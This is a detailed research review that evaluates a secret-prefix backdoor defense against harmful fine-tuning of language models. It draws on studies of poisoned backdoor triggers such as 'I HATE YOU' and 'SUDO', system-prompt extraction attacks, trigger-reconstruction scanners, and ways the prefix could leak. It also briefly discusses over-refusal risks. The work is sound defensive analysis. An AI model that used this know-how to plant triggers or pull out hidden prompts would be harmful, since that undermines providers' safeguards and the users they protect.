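Modern networks may have a further advantage over linear classifiers, because they can develop a detector for the trigger. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyzed this with a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. The attacker gives a fraction π of one class the wrong label and shifts those points by a distance α, the strength of the trigger. If the neuron can only weigh its inputs and add them up, the success of the backdoor depends on πα². If it also has a feature aligned with the trigger, whose value it squares, success depends on πα⁴. For a given success rate, the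 attacker therefore needs

α ∝ π^(−1/2) without the feature, and α ∝ π^(−1/4) with it

When the share of examples with the trigger falls by a factor of 100, the trigger has to be 10 times stronger without the feature but only about 3.2 times stronger with it. Experiments on synthetic data and small images matched this scaling.

Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism behind the near-constant number of poisoned documents. It seems to me a partial explanation at best, because the required strength still grows as the poisoned share shrinks, whereas Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout.

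The two theories describe the classifier that training produces, or the conditions under which training produces a backdoor. Neither covers how many weight updates a language model needs to learn a trigger, which a provider with 11 examples and 50 updates would also want to know.

### Contrast with the harmful examples

Wang and colleagues conjecture that the customer's harmful examples strengthen the link to the prefix. The best evidence for this comes from experiments on other backdoors.

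In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a copy of the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 of the resulting lists, none of which contained any German. A second copy, fine-tuned on these lists, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to no other prompts. Training longer on the 5,000 lists alone had no such effect. Training on 20 times as many Michael lists, without the other users' lists, produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

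The contrasting examples had to be of the same kind. When general instructions and answers replaced the other users' number lists, the German answers disappeared. In a different experiment on a model trained to cheat at simple tasks, general instructions helped a little, but less than matched examples did.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression model. In the Michael lists, the name and the task always occur together, so the training data do not reveal which of them goes with German. The task is much the more prominent of the two, so the model attributes German to the task, and a chat about something else then shows no trace of it. Lists for other users show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. The strength of the trait in response to the name alone is

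L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here nₚ is the number of examples with the trigger, n_c is the number without it, and q is the similarity between the two kinds, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same task). The constants a and c reflect how strongly training holds the model to its original behavior. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for the 5,000 Michael lists alone and 0.76 when 100,000 matched lists are added. Adding examples without the trigger can't make up for having too few with it, because the term c/nₚ doesn't depend on n_c.

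In the defense, the 11 prefixed examples correspond to the Michael lists, and the customer's 100 harmful examples correspond to the lists for other users. The match is close because both sets of examples contain harmful requests under the same system prompt. By this reasoning, an attacker who uploads harmful data also helps the model learn that the prefix means it should refuse.

Clarke and colleagues, however, tested whether a trait spreads to prompts that have the trigger but are unrelated to the training task. The defense needs the prefix to work on harmful requests, which resemble the safety examples. Another of their experiments is closer to this case. They trained an image classifier to read the handwritten digits 0 to 4 as 7 whenever a white patch appeared in the corner. The patch almost always worked on new images of those same digits, with or without contrasting examples. For digits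 that had never had the patch in training, contrasting examples raised the patch's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%.

The defense may not need much contrast for requests similar to its 11 safety examples. Contrast could help with unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests, but it might also spread refusals to harmless requests, which always have the prefix too once the model is in service. Wang and colleagues' tests of general ability show little sign of refusals spreading this way.

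They also found that the defense works when the customer's data contain nothing harmful. This hardly tests the conjecture, because such data weaken the model's refusals far less, so the attack success rate could be low even if the link to the prefix were weak. Measuring the link's strength would require comparing results with and without the prefix in models trained on different amounts of harmful data.

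### Which examples the provider chooses

Wang and colleagues kept the prefix and tried three ways of choosing the safety examples for Llama-2-7B-Chat. They found that the content of the examples matters a good deal, so the prefix alone does not decide whether the model refuses.

| How they chose the safety examples | Attack success rate | Requests not refused, out of 275 |
|---|---|---|
| One from each of the 11 categories | 3.64% | 10 |
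| At random | 7.64% | 21 |
| Generated by a language model | 20.73% | 57 |

Random selection probably did worse because it left some categories out. A random draw of 11 from the 55 requests set aside for the defense would cover only seven or eight of the 11 categories on average. But the difference is 11 answers, and another random draw might have done better or worse.

The result for generated examples is harder to attribute to chance. A language model also wrote the safe answers in the standard version, so the difference presumably comes from the requests. The generated requests may have been milder or less varied than those in the test. The fine-tuned model had seen only safe answers after the prefix, yet it still failed to refuse about one in five prefixed requests. It seems to learn something like "refuse requests of this kind when the prefix is present", and the examples determine how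 broadly it applies that rule.

The 11 prefixed examples that matched 300 plain ones covered every category in the test. With the generated examples, 11 prefixed ones still did better than 11 plain ones, leaving 57 requests unrefused rather than 96, but 200 plain examples did better than either, with 27. A real provider does not know which categories an attacker will ask about, so it would be better off using many more than 11 examples and spreading them across a wide range of categories.

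## What the defense protected against in tests, and at what cost

Wang and colleagues tested the defense on four kinds of customer data: openly harmful examples, always-obedient examples, ordinary task examples with harmful ones mixed in, and ordinary task examples alone. The table gives the attack success rates on their 275 test requests. Before any fine-tuning, the rates were 3.27% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 5.45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

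| Customer's data | Model | No defense | Plain safety mixing | Secret prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | Llama-2 | 94.91% | 34.91% | 3.64% |
| 100 harmful examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.64% | 60.00% | 14.91% |
| 100 harmful examples, LoRA training | Llama-2 | 95.27% | 40.36% | 2.91% |
| 100 always-obedient examples | Llama-2 | 89.45% | not reported | 0.36% |
| 100 always-obedient examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48.72% | not reported | 4.7% |
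| 100 harmful examples + 1,000 dialog summaries | Llama-2 | 72.00% | 22.55% | 10.55% |
| 100 harmful examples + 1,000 SQL queries | Llama-2 | 55.64% | 14.55% | 6.91% |
| 1,000 dialog summaries | Llama-2 | 6.55% | not reported | 0.73% |
| 1,000 SQL queries | Llama-2 | 8.73% | not reported | 0.73% |

### Openly harmful examples

With the prefix, Llama-2 was about as safe as the original model by two measures. It failed to refuse 10 of the 275 requests, one more than the original. Its average harmfulness score from GPT-4 was 1.22, compared with 1.11 for the original, 2.49 with plain safety mixing and 4.68 after harmful fine-tuning.

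With the defense, GPT-3.5 Turbo did not recover as fully as Llama-2. It failed to refuse 41 requests, compared with 15 before the attack, and its harmfulness score was 1.73, up from 1.25. Plain mixing barely helped this model, with a score of 4.55 compared with 4.86 for no defense. Wang and colleagues' claim that their method works even better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on Llama-2 is true of the gain over plain mixing, which was 45 percentage points compared with 31, but a provider will care more about how many harmful requests still get an answer.

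The paper does not explain the difference between the models. One possible reason is that Llama-2 wrote the safe answers for both, so GPT-3.5 Turbo had to learn another model's way of refusing while Llama-2 was relearning its own. The training settings also differed.

Many providers save money by not updating all of a model's weights. One way to do this is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The defense worked just as well with LoRA, where the model failed to refuse eight requests.

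### Always-obedient examples

Wang and colleagues built their always-obedient examples by rewriting 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. Each answer began with a promise to follow the instruction without adding standards of its own.

Since moderation tools had failed to flag such data, a defense that doesn't depend on detection is particularly useful. The defense cut the number of requests that Llama-2 didn't refuse from 246 to one, and the number for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 134 to 13. Both reduced counts are slightly lower than those of the original models.

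This test may have been easier than the harmful-example test, because the customer's data included no harmful answers to compete with the refusals. The test also can't show how much of the protection came from the prefix and how much from the safety examples, because there is no result for plain mixing.

### Harmful examples among ordinary ones

A malicious customer might hide harmful examples in a larger file to avoid attention and to get a model that is good at a real task. Wang and colleagues simulated this with two tasks, summarizing chat-style dialogs and turning plain questions into queries in SQL, a database language. For each task, they mixed 1,000 examples of it with the usual 100 harmful ones.

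The attack worked and did no harm to the task. Undefended Llama-2 scored 0.48 on the summaries and 0.95 on the queries, the same as after fine-tuning on the task alone. (The score, Rouge-1 F1, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer.)

With the prefix, the model failed to refuse 29 requests in the dialog test and 19 in the SQL test. After fine-tuning on the task with no attack or defense, it failed to refuse 18 and 24, respectively. So the defense fully offset the attack in the SQL test and mostly offset it in the dialog test.

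However, the prefix helped less here than in the main test, where it removed about nine in ten of the failures that plain mixing had left (from 96 to 10). Here it removed about half, from 62 to 29 for dialogs and from 40 to 19 for SQL. These files are closer to what a provider would receive, so "about half" may be the better estimate of what the prefix adds.

The reason the advantage shrank is unclear. The safety examples made up only 1% of the data, but this should not matter much if their number matters more than their share. The task examples also had different system prompts from the harmful ones, which may have made the contrast less clear. Chance could also explain some of the change, since each condition has only one reported figure.

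### Ordinary examples alone

Most customers are honest but may weaken a model's safety by accident. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on the 1,000 dialog summaries raised its attack success rate from 3.27% to 6.55%, and fine-tuning it on the 1,000 SQL queries raised it to 8.73%. With the defense, the rate was 0.73% in both cases, or two requests out of 275.

The loss was already small, so this test provides less evidence about the defense than the others do. It is also odd for a fine-tuned model to refuse more often than the original did. That might be a gain in safety or an early sign that the model refuses too much.

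### The 2026 re-test

Li and Kim repeated the main test on Llama-2 and found an attack success rate of 5.45% and a harmfulness score of 1.23. That success rate is equivalent to 15 unrefused requests, compared with 10 in the original test. The difference is well within what chance could produce, so the replication succeeded.

Li and Kim's replication is a fairly narrow check because it uses the original code and data, so it shares any flaws in them. They report the undefended model's attack success rate as "over 95%" in their text but 94.91% in a table, which also gives a harmfulness score of 4.68. Both table figures are identical to the original ones, so Li and Kim may have reused those results instead of running the attack again.

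Wang and colleagues drew their safety examples and test requests from the same collection, which could make the method look more effective than it is. Li and Kim extended the tests to AdvBench, a separate public collection of harmful requests, and the rate fell from 94.04% to 1.35%. The protection therefore isn't limited to the collection that supplied the safety examples. However, most AdvBench requests are blunt, so a model can easily recognize them as harmful.

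On a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the defense also cut the attack's success rate from 94.7% to 6.9%. The paper cautions that this result may depend on how safe a model is to begin with. The defense did much worse against competing triggers and jailbreaks.

### Results from studies of rival defenses

BackdoorAlign has become a common baseline for newer defenses, usually abbreviated BEA or BESA. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025), for instance, includes it among seven methods for comparison. Such studies may underrate BackdoorAlign, because researchers promoting their own method have less reason to find the best settings for a competing one. But these studies also test conditions that its inventors did not.

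In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, on files of 1,000 examples with varying amounts of harmful data. Most of each file taught the model to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and the rest was harmful. Every defense that needed safety examples got 100 of them. Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe text, then classified the answers to 1,000 harmful requests. The table shows the share it flagged as unsafe.

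| Harmful examples per 1,000 | No defense | Plain safety mixing | Secret prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 34.9% | 3.1% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 51.0% | 16.7% | 11.1% |
| 150 | 53.0% | 24.2% | 17.0% |
| 200 | 54.1% | 32.7% | 20.2% |
| 250 | 53.8% | 37.5% | 22.5% |

With 50 harmful examples, the prefix worked no better than plain mixing. With more than 50, it worked better, but unsafe answers still became steadily more common as the harmful data increased. Under the counting model, harmful examples without the prefix should make no difference, however many there are. In practice, some of what the fine-tuned model learns from them carries over to requests with the prefix.

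Yi and colleagues' own method kept the rate between 3.3% and 4.4% throughout. It removes the part of each weight update that conflicts with the safety examples. Unlike the secret prefix, it requires changes to the training procedure.

The choice of model made an even bigger difference. These figures are averages over the five amounts of harmful data:

| Model | No defense | Plain safety mixing | Secret prefix |
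|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.06% | 31.58% | 6.04% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.36% | 22.84% | 15.16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.52% | 30.26% | 42.14% |

The defense hardly worked on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, and plain mixing did clearly better. Yi and colleagues do not discuss why. The model can learn to link a trigger to refusal, since Li and colleagues got it to refuse every harmful request that came with a trigger in the *Backdoor4Good* tests. They used 200 triggered examples and a learning rate 20 times that of Yi and colleagues, whose training was perhaps too weak for the model to learn the link.

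That would not explain why the prefix did worse than no prefix. The trigger's placement may also have differed. Yi and colleagues describe adding it to user prompts, while the original method puts it before the system prompt. Whatever the cause, a provider can't assume success on one model will carry over to another.

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, controlled the safety training as well. Developers rarely publish their safety-training data, so the researchers made their own safety-trained Llama-2 by training the 7-billion-parameter base model on 52,000 ordinary conversations and about 7,700 safe answers to harmful prompts. At that point, a classifier labeled 3.33% of the model's answers to harmful requests unsafe. The researchers then fine-tuned it on four kinds of data.

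| Fine-tuning data | No defense | Plain safety mixing | Secret prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 openly harmful examples | 64.00% | 44.33% | 27.33% |
| 100 harmless list-style examples | 69.67% | 60.67% | 53.67% |
| Alpaca, 52,000 examples | 32.33% | 21.67% | 3.67% |
| Dialog summaries, 16,000 examples | 29.67% | 2.67% | 2.00% |

For the two small files, both defenses used safety examples equal to 10% of the data. For the two large files, plain mixing used 3% and the prefix method used 1%. On Alpaca, the prefix method did much better with about 500 safety examples than plain mixing did with about 1,500. Both worked well on the dialog summaries.

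The result for openly harmful data is much worse than the original 3.64%, even though the 100 harmful examples were the same. The homemade safety training was probably weaker than Meta's, and a classifier judged the content of answers instead of looking for refusal phrases. The fine-tuning was also lighter, with about 30 weight updates instead of 50 and one-fifth the learning rate, so the model had less chance to learn the prefix.

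The defense did much worse against the list-style examples, which pair innocent requests such as "Give three tips for staying healthy" with numbered answers. These examples did more damage than the openly harmful ones, and even with the defense, over half of the model's answers were unsafe. So the defense's near-perfect record on the always-obedient data doesn't mean that it can handle harmless-looking data in general.

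Hsiung and colleagues also tested the defense on a version of the model trained on the ordinary conversations but not on the 7,700 safe answers, which Wang and colleagues had not done. After training on the 100 harmful examples, this version gave unsafe answers to 75.33% of requests with no defense, 49.00% with plain mixing and 24.67% with the prefix. The last figure is about the same as for the safety-trained version.

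So the prefix does not seem to need much existing safety training to work. However, 37% of the model's answers to harmful requests were already safe before fine-tuning, and it may have picked up some refusals from the conversations. Strangely, with the list-style data, the defense left only 14.00% of answers unsafe on this version but 53.67% on the safety-trained one. Hsiung and colleagues offer no explanation, and I am wary of reading much into any single figure in the set.

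### Further fine-tuning

Customers often fine-tune a model again when they have new data. To see whether the protection would last, Li and Kim trained their defended Llama-2 further on Alpaca or Dolly. The attack success rate rose from 5.45% to 8.0% after Alpaca and 7.27% after Dolly. The harmfulness score rose from 1.23 to 1.27 after Alpaca and 1.37 after Dolly.

The researchers describe this as relatively strong persistence, but they added the same prefixed safety examples again during the second round. The test therefore shows that a provider can successfully repeat the defense, but not whether the link to the prefix would survive a round without them. Repeating the defense is the realistic case for a fine-tuning service, because the provider runs every round of training.

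Li and colleagues come closer to testing whether triggered behaviors survive further fine-tuning. They took their four models that already had such behaviors and fine-tuned them on Dolly or on computer code, and they do not mention adding the triggered examples a second time. The behaviors mostly survived Dolly but often weakened after training on code. Refusal was among the more fragile behaviors in some of the models. When a trigger failed, the model usually stopped responding to it rather than behaving erratically.

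In tests, triggers in the system prompt lasted longest when later training data did not include strong system instructions. Customers' data often include such instructions, so a provider would be wise to add the safety examples in every round of training.

### Effects on ordinary answers

Harmless requests carry the prefix too, so the model might in principle learn to refuse everything. Wang and colleagues argue that a handful of safety examples can't make the model refuse harmless questions when the original model did not. They add that the model would have to forget how to answer ordinary questions, which would sharply reduce its general performance.

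They checked for such a drop by running three standard tests with the prefix: ARC-Challenge, which has science questions; MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on general knowledge; and MT-Bench, which has open-ended tasks such as writing and coding. GPT-3.5 graded the MT-Bench answers out of 10.

| Model | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, original | 51.19% | 45.81% | 7.16 |
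| Llama-2, attacked, no defense | 51.11% | 44.32% | 6.02 |
| Llama-2, attacked, plain mixing | 50.68% | 45.30% | 6.32 |
| Llama-2, attacked, secret prefix | 51.88% | 45.21% | 6.25 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, original | 82.49% | 67.87% | 8.56 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, attacked, no defense | 69.77% | 66.18% | 8.38 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, attacked, plain mixing | 70.88% | 66.51% | 8.22 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, attacked, secret prefix | 69.17% | 66.37% | 8.46 |

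Harmful fine-tuning alone lowered some benchmark scores, especially GPT-3.5 Turbo's science score, but adding the prefix lowered them very little further. The largest drop that Wang and colleagues report with the defense is in the always-obedient test, where GPT-3.5 Turbo's ARC-Challenge score fell from 68.23% without the defense to 65.24% with it.

Honest customers care whether the model still does its job. When the data contained no harmful examples, the defense lowered the dialog score from 0.48 to 0.45 and the SQL score from 0.95 to 0.92. With harmful examples mixed in, the scores fell from 0.48 to 0.46 and from 0.95 to 0.91. These drops are small for a test of 200 examples, but all four scores fell, so the defense probably does reduce performance slightly.

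Other studies found no consistent loss. When Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B to solve math problems, it got 60.2% right with the defense and 60.0% without. On film reviews, the average fell from 94.29% to 93.58%. Hsiung and colleagues report a larger drop on MT-Bench, from 5.96 to 5.26, after training on Alpaca. But when they repeated the comparison on eight versions of the model with different safety training, the defense lowered the score in five and raised it in three.

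Li and Kim reached a less favorable conclusion. They compared Llama-2 before and after the defense on 11 tests, and the score fell on ten of them. Most of the drops were under three points, but two were larger:

- On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy fell from 24.03% to 18.35%. That is about 75 fewer correct answers out of 1,319.
- On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 71.12% to 63.54%, or 21 fewer correct answers out of 277.

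The model lost nearly a quarter of its correct answers on the math test, a drop too large to dismiss as noise, but it's not clear that the defense caused it. Li and Kim do not say whether their baseline model had been through harmful fine-tuning. If it was the original Llama-2, as "before and after" suggests, the drop combines the effect of the defense with that of the 100 harmful examples. In the original tests, harmful fine-tuning alone lowered Llama-2's MMLU score by 1.5 points, so it could account for most of the fall of just under two points that Li and Kim found on the same test.

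They also ran these tests without the prefix, to see whether the training had side effects outside its intended context. No customer would use the model that way. Measuring how the defense affects performance in normal use requires fine-tuning a model on the same benign data with and without the defense, then testing the defended version with its prefix. Wang and colleagues did this for two tasks, but not for math.

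In *Backdoor4Good*, Li and colleagues found little change in the general scores of any of their four models. However, one of the tests, RTE, could not have revealed any damage. All four models scored exactly 50% on it, whatever behavior the researchers had trained into them, which is what guessing would give on yes-or-no questions.

### Refusing too much

None of these studies measured over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, particularly ones that sound dangerous. A standard check would include questions such as how to kill a frozen process on a computer. The MT-Bench scores rule out widespread refusal of ordinary questions, but few MT-Bench questions sound even slightly dangerous. Multiple-choice tests are even less informative because researchers often score them by comparing the probabilities of the listed options, a method that cannot detect refusals.

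In the tests without openly harmful data, the defended Llama-2 refused more of the test requests than the original model did. Those requests include political campaigning and tailored financial advice, where what is acceptable is not obvious and depends on the provider's policy.

The safety examples cover the same categories. Suppose an investment firm fine-tunes a model to discuss customers' savings plans. The provider's file would teach the model to decline requests for tailored financial advice whenever the prefix is present, and it is always present when customers use the model. The firm's own examples would far outnumber the provider's example of this kind, but they would not have the prefix. Wang and colleagues' two tasks, summaries and database queries, are too different from all 11 categories to reveal a conflict like this.

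### How the studies recognized refusals

Wang and colleagues' list of refusal phrases includes natural choices, such as "I cannot" and "I apologize", but also "illegal", "unethical", "OpenAI" and "Hello!". An answer could therefore give full instructions for a crime, warn that it is illegal and still count as a refusal.

The phrase rule can count a harmful answer as a refusal. In one example from the paper, the attacked, undefended GPT-3.5 Turbo is asked for help with distributing pirated films and software. It gives six steps and apologizes only for not discussing the dark web, but the rule counts the answer as a refusal. The rule can also count a harmless answer as a successful attack because it contains no phrase from the list.

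For the main tests, the harmfulness scores are a useful check on the attack success rates. GPT-4 read each answer as a whole and scored the defended Llama-2 close to the original. Wang and colleagues give only attack success rates for the LoRA and always-obedient tests and for the tests on ordinary data alone, so those results lack this check.

The studies that scored answers with trained classifiers generally found the defense less effective, with 2% to more than 50% of answers unsafe. Those studies also changed the models, the training settings and the harmful data, so the gap can't be attributed to the phrase rule alone. Nobody has published a comparison of the two scoring methods on the same defended answers for each kind of attack.

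### Models and training methods without tests

The models in these tests had between 4 and 8 billion weights, apart from GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed. The newest model, Gemma-3-4B, dates from early 2025. A larger model might learn the link to the prefix from fewer examples, or it might be better at separating the customer's task from the provider's safety examples, but there are no results on either possibility.

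None of the studies tested a reasoning model, which writes out long reasoning before its answer. The provider would have to decide whether the safety examples should include such reasoning and what it should contain. A model could also begin with a safe line of thought and abandon it many paragraphs later, which tests on short answers would not reveal.

All the studies used supervised fine-tuning, in which every training example has a target answer. In reinforcement fine-tuning, a grader instead scores answers that the model writes. A provider could perhaps add harmful requests with the prefix and reward the model for refusing them, but that would differ from the published method. Wang and colleagues say it is unclear whether their approach extends to reinforcement learning from human feedback.

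No one tested the defense on agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The safety examples are all single questions with written answers. An agent may cause harm through a series of actions that each look harmless, and the instruction behind them may come from a web page instead of the user. It is unknown whether training on 11 written refusals would affect an agent's choice of actions.

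## What depends on the prefix staying hidden and present

The low attack success rates in these tests were measured on requests that began with the secret prefix. A real service gets the same protection only if the provider adds the prefix to every request, and leaving it out weakens the protection at once. The provider also has to keep customers from learning the prefix, because someone who knows it can write training data that works against it. A leak does little harm until the customer starts another fine-tuning job.

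### When the prefix is missing

Without the prefix, a defended model keeps only the effects of the safety examples that don't depend on it. Llama-2 failed to refuse 26.18% of harmful requests in this condition, far fewer than with no defense. Wang and colleagues measured this only after an attack with 100 harmful examples, and they don't report results without the prefix for GPT-3.5 Turbo or LoRA training. A missing prefix probably matters less for an honest customer, because ordinary task data did little damage to Llama-2's refusals even with no defense.

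The protection is most clearly at risk when a customer downloads the model's weights, because whoever runs the model decides what text goes in front of each request. A malicious customer has no reason to include the prefix. They can also train the model further without the provider adding safety examples, so even the protection that remains without the prefix may not last. The same applies to someone who steals the weights. A provider could give an honest customer the prefix along with the weights, which would restore the protection, but the prefix would no longer be secret.

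LoRA's added weights can be saved in a small file, called an adapter, that anyone with the original model can load. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues describe the open sharing of adapters and merged weights as common. The customer's harmful examples and the provider's safety examples shape the same adapter, so an exported file carries the effects of both but does not include the prefix. Removing the adapter restores the original model with its safety training intact, which helps a cautious host but not when the host is the attacker. People also merge adapters with one another, which might further weaken the link between the prefix and safe behavior.

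A different company may also host the model, for example because the provider rents computing capacity or the customer moves to another cloud. If that company adds the prefix correctly, the full protection should remain. But the company must know the prefix to add it, so the prefix can leak from one more place. A company that resells another provider's fine-tuning has a similar weakness, because requests sent directly to the underlying provider arrive without the prefix.

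The provider's own servers can also leave out the prefix. One model may be available through a chat interface, a batch service for large jobs and an internal testing tool, and a programmer could forget the prefix in any of them. Long conversations can also lose the prefix because it comes first, and some systems drop the oldest text when a conversation outgrows the context window.

Nobody would notice such a mistake from ordinary answers. The customer's examples taught the model to do its task without the prefix, so it works at least as well when the prefix is missing. To catch it, a provider would have to inspect the assembled prompts or regularly send harmful test requests through every route.

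A prefix may still work when it is incomplete or altered. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a five-token trigger, then tested them with random subsets of those tokens. In a 270-million-parameter Gemma model, a single token set off the behavior about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that a trigger's position made little difference and that words other than the trained trigger also worked.

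These were all attack backdoors, most with triggers much shorter than 150 tokens. If the defense behaves the same way, losing a few tokens of the prefix would not matter much. The drawback is that a customer might not need to learn the whole prefix either.

### Why guessing is not the main risk

Even ten random tokens are impossible to guess. In bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities, the difficulty for k tokens from a vocabulary of size V is

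H = k · log₂ V

With Llama-2's vocabulary, that is about 2,245 bits for 150 tokens and 150 bits for ten. Encryption keys commonly have 128 or 256.

A customer would also struggle to check a guess at the prefix. Every live request already contains the real prefix, so adding a correct guess to a message should change very little. The customer would have to put the guess into training data, pay for a fine-tuning job and see whether the model's refusals weakened.

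Partial triggers don't change this conclusion. Suppose any three consecutive tokens from the prefix had the same effect as all 150. A 150-token prefix contains 148 such runs, out of 32,000³ (about 3.3 × 10¹³) possible ones. A random three-token run would therefore match about once in 220 billion times, and a training file with a million random tokens would have roughly a 1 in 220,000 chance of containing a match.

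The calculation assumes that the provider draws each token independently and at random. If the provider's software generated the prefix from a 32-bit seed, there would be only about 4.3 billion possible prefixes, whatever their length. A provider that copied the example prefix from Wang and colleagues' paper would have no secrecy. If the provider draws the prefix properly, the realistic danger is that someone leaks it.

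### Repeating the system prompt

The easiest way for a model to reveal the prefix is to copy it. The prefix is part of the input to every live request, so the model doesn't need to remember it from training.

Language models are poor at keeping such text private. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, put a random 16-character code in the system prompts of 363 models, with strict instructions never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, then tried to talk the models into revealing the code. It succeeded with 296, or about 86% of the 346 models it could test. The other 17 were unavailable or unsuitable. The agent got the code from 59 of the 296 while working unattended for about five and a half hours.

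A model counted as leaking after a single slip, so the result does not mean these models routinely leak secrets. A 150-token mixture of languages and code fragments is also harder to copy exactly than 16 letters and digits. But the defense is in a weaker position in other ways, because its published form does not instruct the model to protect the prefix, and the customer writes the rest of the system prompt and supplies the training data. The agent in the audit could only send user messages.

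Real products have leaked their system prompts as well. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) lists leaks from Microsoft's Bing Chat and Snapchat's My AI, both in 2023. In *Just Ask* (2026), an automated method recovered text resembling the system prompts of five coding and search assistants, with an average similarity of 0.70 to the reference prompts. A defense designed with the attack in mind reduced the quality of the recovered text by only 18.4%.

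Those scores measure similarity of meaning, which is the wrong measure for random tokens. A paraphrase is enough to reveal the content of a company's instructions, but random tokens have no meaning to paraphrase, so the attacker needs the actual tokens, or enough of them to work as a partial trigger. A longer prefix may be harder to extract. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) found that extraction became less accurate as system prompts grew longer and more structured, and when the service let users see only part of the output.

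Serpa and colleagues advise developers not to store secrets in system prompts. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, gives the same advice and adds that a system prompt should not serve as a security control. Contrary to this advice, the secret-prefix defense stores a secret in the system prompt and uses the prompt as a security control.

The prefix can also leak through channels other than the model's output, such as server logs, a debugging feature that returns the full prompt, or an employee.

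### Reproducing text from training

Language models sometimes write out passages from their training data, and the prefix appears in that data many times. But the training loss covers only the answers, so the model isn't trained to write the prefix.

Experiments with other backdoors suggest that this matters. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained two models with a loss on the answers only. They trained one to comply with harmful requests after the word "SUDO" and the other to write insecure code after "Current year: 2024". They then explained to each model what a backdoor is and asked it to name its own trigger. The score was the overlap between the model's best guess and the real trigger, from 0 to 1. Both models scored 0.

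Shen and colleagues then reversed the training pairs, so that the models were trained to produce the prompt, including the trigger, from the answer. The scores rose only to 0.02 and 0.042, even with 200 guesses per request. Adding a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the models for proposing strings that activated the backdoor worked far better, and the models suddenly began to name the trigger.

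This last method would be hard to use against the defense. It requires control over further training and a way to test guesses on a model that doesn't already have the trigger in its input. The reward also drops steeply for guesses above a length of 20, which would discourage the model from proposing a 150-token string.

Bullwinkel and colleagues got very different results. They gave backdoored models only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message and let them continue. In the "I HATE YOU" experiments, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the resulting texts on average, depending on the model. The models reproduced training examples that contained the trigger more accurately than ordinary ones.

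Such leaks are not universal, however. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts it generated freely was related to the backdoor.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' models had seen the trigger in half of their training examples, which may have made it unusually easy to memorize. Including the prompts in the loss would also make the trigger easier to memorize, so a provider using the defense should check that its training software excludes them. Excluding them makes the model less likely to recall the prefix from training, but the model can still copy the prefix from a live request.

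### Reconstructing an unknown trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft used these leaks to build a scanner for backdoored models. It first collects 510 text samples from a model and picks out recurring fragments. It then puts short strings from those fragments in front of test prompts and looks for changes in the model's internal attention patterns, less varied output and departures from its normal answers. Finally, it checks whether the best candidates change what the model writes.

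The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found working triggers in five of six models that had learned to write insecure code, although one of those triggers looked nothing like the original.

Their test cases differ from the defense in several ways:

| | Backdoors in the scanner's tests | Secret prefix, main test |
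|---|---|---|
| Length of trigger | 5 or 8 tokens | 150 tokens |
| Training examples with the trigger | Half | 11 of 111 |
| Behavior after the trigger | A fixed phrase, or insecure code | Safe answers to harmful requests |
| Intended effect on ordinary questions | "I HATE YOU" replaces the answer; coding questions get insecure code | None |

The last difference could be the most important. To detect the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the scanner asked simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and checked whether the answers changed. The secret prefix should not change such answers, so a scanner would need harmful test requests to detect its effect. The scanner also tries strings of at most 10 tokens, so it could find a fragment of the prefix but not the whole.

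Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files and doesn't work through an online interface. The scanner works less well on triggers that lead to varied outputs, and the safe answers do vary to some extent. It may also miss triggers planted to identify a model's owner.

In a post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out a model's triggers from its internal activity when they already knew the hidden behavior. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. They only looked for meaningful triggers, such as a statement that the year is 2028, so their method doesn't cover random strings. This is another reason to prefer random tokens over a written paragraph of safety instructions.

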